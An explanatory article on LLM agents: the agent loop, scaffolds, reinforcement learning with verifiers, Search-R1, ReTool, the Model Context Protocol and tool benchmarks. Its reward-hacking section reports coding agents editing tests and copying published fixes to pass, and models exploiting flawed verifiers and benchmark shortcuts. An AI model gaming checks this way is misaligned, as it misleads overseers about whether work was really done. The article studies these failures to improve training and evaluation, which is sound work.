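# Tool use, multi-agent collaboration and self-improvement as routes to more capable LLM agents

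## What an LLM agent is and three ways to extend it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. When asked a question, it writes an answer and stops. An LLM agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then chooses another action, and the loop continues until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. People use agents to write software, browse the web, analyse company finances and do parts of scientific research.

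Building a better model is the obvious way to get a better agent. Developers have also tried giving agents tools, having several agents work together, and letting agents improve their own training, code or research methods.

### The agent loop

The standard example of an agent's task is fixing a bug. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, describes a programmer typing "fix the failing tests". The request doesn't include the cause of the failure, so the model first runs the test suite. It reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits one and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the model repeats the loop using the new error message.

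An LLM agent passes only text from one step to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each step, the model produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something. The software carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model writes a message instead of another tool call. This rule doesn't check the work, so a message saying that a bug is fixed ends the loop even if the bug remains.

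Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the loop in symbols. Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, starting from the task description $h_0$. Let $\pi$ be the rule that picks an action (in practice, the model) and $E$ the environment that responds. Then

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $\oplus$ just means "append". In the example, $h_0$ is the request to fix the tests, $a_0$ is the command that runs them, $o_0$ is the error output, and $h_1$ is all three together. The notation leaves out one thing, which is that the environment changes too. The same test command returns an error before the edit and a pass after it.

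The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. The limit is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and fill the window. Codex and Claude Code both handle this by replacing the history with a shorter summary, which the agent then works from. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

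Interleaving reasoning with action dates back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* prompted a model to alternate between actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and written "thoughts", which don't change the environment but stay in the history. According to *LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of more than two hundred works, models trained to reason have since replaced this kind of prompting.

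### Weights and scaffold

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and $\Sigma$ stands for the scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness". The scaffold is everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. When an agent fixes a bug, the weights supply the guess about which line is wrong. The scaffold runs the command, returns the output to the model and determines which actions need a human's permission.

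An agent's performance can depend heavily on its scaffold, and the best scaffold can differ between models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in the Codex scaffold but 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 100% compared with 92.3% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In the logs, GPT-5.4 tried to read answers off the image of a chart in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs, which partly explains the difference. Across the models, chart-reading worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time as a fallback when the code had failed.

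Better models may not make the problem go away. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model tested gained the most from a structured scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

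A benchmark score reflects both a model and its scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well the rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model plus its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even unlimited similar tasks would raise those figures by at most about 0.1, because the main limitation is that the models were tested in too few scaffolds.

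### What each route changes

Tools expand the set of actions an agent can take. A model on its own can only write text, but with a search engine and a way to run code, $\pi$ can also select a search or a program to run at every step. Adding tools doesn't require changing the weights, although developers can also train a model to use its tools well.

Adding agents increases the number of separate contexts. Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent if one model instance runs one continuous loop, however many tools it has and however much it criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has two or more instances, each with its own history, that exchange messages or pass on results. In Claude Code, for instance, the main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which works in its own context window and sends back a summary. This keeps the subagent's file searches out of the main agent's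 history, but the main agent also doesn't receive anything the summary omits, which may include important information. How much this matters presumably depends on which agents communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, from a single agent to teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between members.

Self-improvement changes the weights $\theta$ or the scaffold $\Sigma$. Ren and colleagues require that the agent's own activity produce the change and that the change last. An agent that reads an error message and tries a different fix doesn't meet the second condition, because it has changed only its history, which is lost when the task ends. Saving the lesson to a memory file that later sessions load would count as self-improvement. Updating the weights is slow, takes a lot of compute and affects everything the model does, while scaffold updates are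 quick and easy to undo. Recursive self-improvement, in which the improved agent makes the next improvement, is a stronger claim and requires separate evidence.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the field in much the same way in their survey of agentic reasoning. The routes can overlap, as when an agent writes itself a new tool and keeps it, which combines tool use with self-improvement.

### Exams and environments

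For a long time, researchers usually tested language models with exam questions, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in MMLU. The prompt contains all the information the model gets, and the model can answer in a single response.

Kim and colleagues require three things before they call a benchmark agentic. Later steps must depend on what the agent observed earlier, part of the relevant state must be hidden until the agent goes looking for it, and the agent must revise its plan as evidence comes in. Bug-fixing has all three, since nobody can plan the edit before finding the faulty file. They also give a criterion in symbols. If $R_{\text{int}}$ is the best score achievable with interaction and $R_{\text{one}}$ the best achievable in a single pass, a task is agentic when

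$$\frac{R_{\text{int}} - R_{\text{one}}}{R_{\text{int}}} > \delta$$

for some threshold $\delta$ that depends on the task. The label is therefore relative to the models of the day. A model good enough to write the correct patch at first sight would turn a bug-fixing benchmark back into an exam.

The distinction matters most for teams of agents. If five models answer the same questions and vote, their mistakes can cancel out, but if one agent makes a wrong edit in a shared environment, the other agents build their next steps on it.

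### Reinforcement learning, verifiers and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a common recipe in which each attempt scores 1 or 0 and the algorithm compares it with other attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempted bug fixes pass, the average score is 0.25. The passes are 0.75 above the average, so training makes them more likely, while the failures are 0.25 below it, so training makes them less likely. The usual version then divides these differences by the spread of the scores. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, no score differs from the average, so the model learns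 nothing from the group.

The verifier is whatever assigns the 1 or the 0. It may be a test suite, a program that compares answers with a key, a proof checker, another language model acting as a judge, or a person. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. A checker that compares character by character rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake, because a wrong program passes if no test catches its error. Some LLM judges have approved answers that consisted of a single colon.

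Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. When experimenters flipped the rewards on a random 40% of questions, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Another verifier had one systematic flaw, in that it tended to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with it solved 0.6% of its arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier. Random noise can also do harm (a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped), but it has no pattern that the model can learn to exploit.

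Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, observed it while training coding agents on real bug reports, with test suites as verifiers. Some agents looked up the fix that the project's developers had already published, and others edited the tests. Attempts that retrieved the published fix passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall, so training would reinforce this behavior. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, in environments that the team had already hardened.

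The team then filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions, and monitored the agents' behaviour for shortcuts. Across three versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But a count of hacks includes only those somebody thought to look for, and the team expects any fixed reward to stop working as models get stronger.

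### Three questions for any claimed gain

Whenever someone reports that tools, teamwork or self-improvement made an agent better, it is worth asking:

1. Was the comparison compute-matched, meaning that the rival systems could spend the same tokens, steps or money?
2. Who or what checked the result?
3. Did the gain carry over to tasks that nobody used in development?

Compute comes first because agents can often become more accurate by using more of it. A team that uses five times as much compute as a single agent may well outperform it, but that would be little evidence that teamwork helped. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by giving their single agent proportionally more rounds than each member of a team. Systems with the same accuracy can also differ in cost. In the CORE-Bench study, GPT-5.3-Codex and a high-effort setting of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly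 60% less.

Reliable checking matters for benchmarks as much as for training. Nadgir and colleagues reviewed agents' logs from CORE-Bench Hard and found that 20 of the 45 original tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file that already contained it. They also found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answer keys. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose either problem.

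Developers who work against a fixed benchmark adjust prompts, timeouts and recovery rules to fix whatever failed last time, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Nadgir and colleagues tested this with 19 new tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, fields that the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve agents, all in the Codex scaffold, scored between 84% and 100% on the new tasks. GPT-5.4 at medium effort dropped from 94.9% on the original benchmark to 89.5%, or 17 of the 19 new tasks, so one more success would have erased almost all of the drop.

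## Training a model to use search and code: Search-R1 and ReTool

Developers can give a model a search engine by describing it in the prompt. But the model may search for facts it can already recall, or guess an answer when it should search, so researchers have also tried training models to use tools well.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (*Toolformer*, 2023) wanted a model to learn to use tools without people marking where the calls should go. They gave GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. GPT-J went through ordinary web text and proposed places for calls. One text gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. The model inserted a call just before the number to look up the river's length, and the question-answering system returned "6,853 km".

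The researchers then kept only the calls that made the following text easier to predict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Let $L(z)$ be the loss on the next five tokens, with the nearest counting most, when the model has first seen some extra text $z$. A call $c$ with result $r$ survived if

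$$\min\{L(\varnothing),\, L(c)\} - L(c, r) \ge \tau$$

where $\varnothing$ means no extra text and $\tau$ is a threshold. The first term is the better of two predictions, one made without any call and one made with the call but not its result. This means that the result itself has to provide the improvement. The Nile call lowered the loss by 2.08. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, which made the loss slightly worse. The last step was to train GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it.

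The trained model solved 40.4% of the maths word problems in the ASDiv dataset. With its tool calls switched off, it solved 14.8%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%.

However, a tool call can make text easier to predict without helping the model do a task better. For a web page headed "Catch this fast train to success", the model searched Wikipedia and got an apparently irrelevant article about a 1971 pop song, yet this lowered the loss by 0.92. GPT-J also proposed each call separately, so no training example showed one call building on the result of another, and the model couldn't rephrase a search that had failed. The method was also inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls to the calculator.

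### A Search-R1 episode

Showing the model complete examples of good tool use would solve some of these problems, but someone has to produce the examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length largely from rewards for correct final answers. Within months, several groups extended the method to tools. *ReSearch* (2025) and *Search-R1* both applied it to search without using worked examples.

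*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training questions came from the public collections Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to reason first, write a query between two markers if it lacked some knowledge, and put its final answer between another two, but it gave no advice about what makes a good query.

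One example in the Search-R1 paper asks for the birthplace, city and state, of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The trained model writes that it must first identify the singer, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model, runs the search and pastes the results, which mention Britney Spears, into the text. The model then searches for Spears's birthplace, and the results give it as McComb, Mississippi. Although this already answers the question, the model runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". A program compares this with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 because the two match. A version of the model trained without search incorrectly named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston", which would earn 0.

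Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its conclusion. It looks more like a wasted call, since the model's stated reason was that it still needed to find the city and state.

 

That search was probably unnecessary. The reward didn't discourage it, because a correct answer earned 1 whether the model searched twice or three times.

### From reward to weights

After an episode, the training algorithm has a long sequence of tokens and a single number. Search-R1 mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the weights to increase

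$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $t$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the episode went than expected. When $A_t$ is positive, making the token more likely increases $J$, but the clip removes any benefit from raising the ratio beyond $1+\epsilon$. Jin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

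The remaining symbol, $I_t$, is a mask that equals 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. Without the mask, a correct answer about Britney Spears would also train the model to write about Louisiana magnolia and golden Anjou pear, because the Wikipedia passage on the perfume mentions them. The model didn't write those words, so it shouldn't be rewarded for them. The model still reads the passage, since the mask only affects which tokens the training makes more or less likely. Leaving the mask out cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 43.1% to 34.3%.

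PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, the critic, which needs training of its own. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead uses the comparison between attempts described earlier. In symbols, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. In the earlier example, with two successes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

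$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{0.75}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes get more weight. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would not change the advantages, because the formula cancels out both the shift and the change in scale of the rewards.

Jin and colleagues tried both PPO and GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed in long runs. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, GRPO averaged 35.0%, against 43.1% for PPO. With the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO, at 39.6% to 38.5%.

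### What search training added

Jin and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of factual questions and compared them with models trained with the same reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine. The table gives these results alongside those of ReTool, a similar project for code.

| System and starting model | Test | Text-only training | Training with the tool |
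|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-3B base | Average of seven question sets | 22.9% | 30.3% |
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-7B base | Average of seven question sets | 27.6% | 43.1% |
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-14B base | Average of seven question sets | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| ReTool, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| ReTool, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 49.3% |

A model with Wikipedia would be expected to beat one without it on factual questions, so it is more informative to compare the trained model with untrained models that also had the search engine. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 30.4% when the software searched once, using the question itself, and put the results in the prompt. Two methods that prompted the model to search repeatedly did worse, at 23.9% and 20.6%. The search engine alone therefore doesn't explain the trained model's 43.1%, and training seems to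 have taught the model something about using search.

Much of the gain carried over to new questions. On the five of the seven question sets that were not used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 42%, compared with 28% after text-only training. But the smallest base model did worse with search on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts, scoring 8.8% compared with 22.4% after text-only training. All the tests used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same search engine as in training, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to new tools.

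Training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight H100 chips, which is small by the standards of AI companies.

### ReTool

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, used the same approach at ByteDance to teach a model to run code while solving maths problems, but they trained it on examples before starting reinforcement learning. To make the examples, they took written solutions, used an automatic process to replace hand calculations with short programs and their outputs, and discarded any solution with a wrong final answer. They trained the model on these examples for two passes through the data. They then applied reinforcement learning with PPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise.

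A ReTool episode works much like one in Search-R1. The model reasons in text and writes a program between two markers, a separate computer runs it, and the output, including any error messages, goes back into the text. In one problem, the model had to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 for which a simple rule for giving change uses the fewest coins possible. Its program failed because it called an undefined function. The model read the error, added the definition and eventually reached the right answer, 610. As in Search-R1, the training masks the tool's output.

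Feng and colleagues call this self-correction emergent because their examples did not explicitly teach it. That may be slightly overstated, since a text-only solution from before the reinforcement learning already contains "Wait, no. Let me recompute each equation properly". The model therefore had at least the habit of rechecking its work.

The test was AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, the untrained model scored 26.7%, and the worked examples alone raised this to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning with code raised the score to 67.0% after 400 steps, while the text-only version reached 40.0% after 1,080. Steps don't measure compute, so the comparison isn't quite matched for compute. But the tool-using model's average response shrank during training from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as short programs replaced long calculations, so its higher score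 probably didn't come from writing more.

The advantage on the 2025 problems was less than half as large, at 12.6 percentage points. Feng and colleagues ran each test 32 times, which reduces random variation in the results, but 30 problems is still a small sample.

### Tools and current models

Models in 2026 can do far more without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of results on the benchmark of the same name, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on its 2,500 expert-level questions with reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, code and other tools. A Hacker News thread on the *System Card* lists 59.0% and 64.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026. The gain from tools fell from 7.9 points to 5.5 because the newer model answered more questions correctly without tools and did no better with them, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

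The comparison for Mythos Preview combines the effects of tools and extra compute. With tools, the model could use up to 3 million tokens, and the scaffold condensed the history every 50,000. Search could also let the model cheat by finding online discussions of the exam's questions. Anthropic blocked known sources of such discussions and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the transcripts and flag answers that seemed to come from them. Confirmed cases counted as wrong.

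Exams probably understate the value of tools, because a model can attempt an exam question from memory but can't fix a bug without a tool to open the files.

### What a tool can supply

The usual argument for tools is that they provide exact calculation, fresh information and feedback from something other than the model. ReTool gives a good example of the benefit of exact calculation. In one problem, the model has to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 when any one of its digits is changed to 1. Without code, the model answered 5624, which meets the condition but isn't the largest number that does. With code, it searched through the digits and found 5694. Exact calculation only helps if the model calculates the right thing. Dividing 85 patients by 23 correctly gives about 3.70, but that result is useless if the problem calls for a different calculation.

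The evidence on fresh information is weaker because Search-R1 used a copy of Wikipedia that was already about seven years old. The experiments show that a model can learn to look things up, but not that it can cope with news or with websites that contradict each other. Retrieving more text can also hurt performance. The average score fell from 43.1% to 40.0% when each search returned five passages instead of three, and Jin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant passages taught the model to rely less on what it found.

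Feedback has a similar limit. An error message shows that a program didn't run, but a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

### Longer episodes and more tools

Search-R1 allowed four actions per episode. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how research has since moved from single tool calls to long sequences that combine many tools, where the agent must also track what it has changed and recover from failures. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train lead agents that delegate work to subagents.

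Long episodes make a single final reward much less informative. In GRPO's basic form, every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the perfume episode were one of the two successes in eight, the needless search for McComb would get +1.73, just like the search that identified Britney Spears. These errors may average out over enough attempts, but with a hundred calls per attempt that could take a very long time. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) compared alternative tools from the same point in a task and found that, at many points, the model's preferred tool was not the one that succeeded most often. It proposes training on pairs of these choices, so that the model gets feedback on individual calls.

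*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter agent and reports that a wrong call may not become apparent until many turns later. Its training adds a second advantage for the process, which compares failed attempts only with each other. This should help with hard tasks, where all eight attempts may fail and the ordinary formula gives the model nothing to learn from.

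The best training recipe seems to depend on the model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on TravelPlanner, where an agent combines several tools to plan a trip under many constraints. Smaller models benefited from rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned efficiently from a simpler reward. About 1,000 training tasks of mixed difficulty worked best, on TravelPlanner and on other tasks. They also found that an unstable environment made the model worse, perhaps because good tool calls can then fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

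### Needless calls and answers nobody can check

Search-R1 and ReTool, both from 2025, aimed to teach a model when to use a tool, but the models mostly learned to use it more. Search-R1's model made more searches as training went on, and ReTool's ended up writing code for nearly 98% of the questions. Such frequent use may be fine for competition maths, but each call takes time and costs money. *HarnessBridge* (2026) lists among the problems of long-running agents repeated calls, rising costs, outdated context and errors that spread.

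Xu and colleagues give a general objective that charges for calls:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}\right]$$

With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.05 per search, a correct answer would earn 0.90 after two searches and 0.85 after three, so training would discourage the third search. But $\lambda$ is hard to choose. At 0.5 per search, a correct answer after two searches would earn 0, the same as guessing "Houston" immediately.

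A harder limit is that training requires a way to check answers. Search-R1 and ReTool both used short answers that a program could compare with a key, and even then an exact match would reject a correct answer written as "McComb, MS". A market analysis or a literature review has no such key. Developers can ask another language model to grade the work against a list of criteria, but then the agent may learn to score well without doing better work, as in the reward hacking described earlier. Training tasks that models set for themselves need a verifier too.

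## Connecting a model to many tools: the Model Context Protocol and calls from code

Search-R1 and ReTool each taught a model to use a single tool. An AI office assistant may need a company's email, calendar, documents and customer database. Developers describe these tools in the prompt and rely on the model to work out which one to use, so they don't have to retrain it whenever the company adds a service.

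### What the model sees

A tool reaches the model as text. The text usually contains a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. This is a shortened version of an example from *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a page in the specification of a widely used standard:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
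  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}}
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, which stores data as labelled fields. This schema requires one argument, `location`, which must be text. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model writes a call:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
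```

The scaffold sends the call to the program behind the tool. The program returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and the scaffold adds this to the history. If the call fails, a good error message helps the model correct it. In another of the specification's examples, the model enters a departure date in the past, and the error message includes today's date.

The model never sees the tool's program, so it depends on the description, and a schema can leave out details it needs. For example, a schema that only requires a due date to be text doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". One fix is to add a few sample calls to the description. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that this raised accuracy on calls with complex arguments from 72% to 90% in the company's internal tests.

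### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services used to require up to 200 integrations, one for each pair. If they all follow one standard, thirty are enough, because each application and service implements it once. Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a company's files. The AI application, called the host, runs one client for each server it connects to. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back descriptions like the one above, which the host puts into the model's context. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments, the server runs the tool, and the client returns the result to the model. The model never contacts the server directly, so the host can check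 each call. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

MCP standardises these messages, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that applications have no single required way to declare which servers they use. One chat program, NextChat, reads its servers from a configuration file.

Since July 2026, the protocol itself has kept no state between requests. If an agent is filling a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model has to include it in every later call. This makes servers easier to run, since any copy of a server can answer any request. However, an agent could presumably lose access to its basket if the scaffold summarised the history and left out the identifier.

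In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the fund. A group of core maintainers decides which changes enter the specification, and the project plans two releases a year from March 2027.

At the time of the transfer, the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). By July 2026, monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits had reached nearly half a billion, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, four times that at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor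 measure of the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

### What a large catalogue costs

Suppose an agent has 200 tools and each description takes 300 tokens. The descriptions take up 60,000 tokens, or 30% of a 200,000-token context window, before any work begins. The model processes them again at every step, because the scaffold sends the whole prompt each time. Over ten steps, that comes to 600,000 tokens. Providers can cache the repeated text, which lowers the price, but the text still takes up space in the window.

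Real descriptions are often longer than 300 tokens. In Anthropic's example, 58 tools from five services take about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. At that length, 200 tools would take about 190,000 tokens and nearly fill the window.

Tool results also take up space in the context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the context when the first tool returns it, and then the model has to write it out again as an argument for the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. With the 200 tools above, the agent would use at least 110,000 tokens to copy one document, and it might make copying errors.

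Models also tend to choose tools less accurately as the list grows, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Anthropic reports that similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, are a common source of errors. Developers could divide the tools among several agents, but Kim and colleagues found that performance on tool-heavy tasks drops when agents split the work.

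### Searching for tools on demand

One remedy is to keep most tool descriptions out of the context until the model needs them. The model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens. If the user asks about a code change on GitHub, the model searches for "github", and the scaffold loads the few descriptions that match.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. That is an 89% reduction, although the company's post puts it at 85%. Accuracy also rose in internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Extra compute is an unlikely explanation, since tool search normally reduces the number of tokens. But Anthropic sells the feature and doesn't describe the test tasks, so it's hard to know how far the gains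 would carry over to other tasks.

Tool search adds a step, and it can miss a tool with a poor description. A search for "customer orders" should find a tool called `search_customer_orders`, but might not find one called `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query". Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded, and expects less benefit from search when an agent has fewer than ten tools.

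### Calling tools from code

Even with tool search, the transcript passes through the context twice. The other remedy is for the model to write a program that calls the tools. The program runs on a separate, restricted computer and returns only what the model needs.

Anthropic gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the agent fetches each person's 50 to 100 expenses separately. They all enter the context, and the model has to add them up itself. With code, the model writes a short script that fetches the expenses, adds them up, compares the totals with the budgets and prints the names of the people who overspent. Only two or three names enter the context instead of up to 2,000 expenses, and the model doesn't have to run again after every call.

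Before MCP existed, CodeAct (2024) had models act by writing Python instead of filling in JSON arguments, and reported that agents succeeded more often that way.

The reduction in token use depends on the task. For the transcript, a single example chosen to illustrate the method, Anthropic estimates that code would cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000 (98.7%), because the model reads only the two tool descriptions it needs and the script passes the document directly from one service to the other. On a set of complex research tasks, average use fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297 (37%). The accuracy gains were small. For example, the score on one internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

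Calling tools from code also hides information that the model might have used. The script in the travel example adds up every expense it receives, so if the expense tool also returned a laptop purchase, the script would count it as travel. The model might notice the mistake if it read the items, but it sees only the final names. Anthropic advises against the method when the model should reason about the intermediate results. Developers also need to isolate and monitor the computer that runs the code, since nobody has reviewed what the model wrote.

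### Tools that agents write for themselves

An agent can save a working script it has written as a function and call it again later. Anthropic suggests storing such functions in folders with written instructions, so that an agent gradually builds up its own set of tools. An agent that produces the travel report every quarter could run the saved function instead of rewriting the script.

Anthropic gives no measurements of how much this kind of self-improvement helps. A saved function keeps its errors, so one that wrongly counted the laptop as travel would do so every quarter until someone noticed. Testing functions before saving them would catch some of these errors, but the agent would need a verifier to do this. A large enough collection of functions also becomes another catalogue for the agent to search.

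### A benchmark with real servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use real MCP servers. Human experts wrote 1,000 tasks covering 36 servers and 220 tools. For each task, the model sees 6 to 37 tools but needs only 2 to 8 of them, and the request doesn't name any. Nearly all tasks (98.6%) require tools from at least two servers.

One task is to find the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising and the start date and location of the user's most successful advertising campaign. The answer key lists five claims, including that three campaigns tie for first place. A judge model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and an answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5, an open model, found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place and reported that the data was missing. It got two of the five claims, scored 0.4 and failed. GPT-5 found the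 campaigns in a Notion database, reported the tie and passed.

The passing mark is fairly lenient, since an answer with three correct claims and one wrong one still passes. Each tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on which of three judge models Bandi and colleagues used.

The best of the 20 models in the paper, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks. By late October 2026, the top scores on the leaderboard of Scale AI, which created the benchmark, were 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

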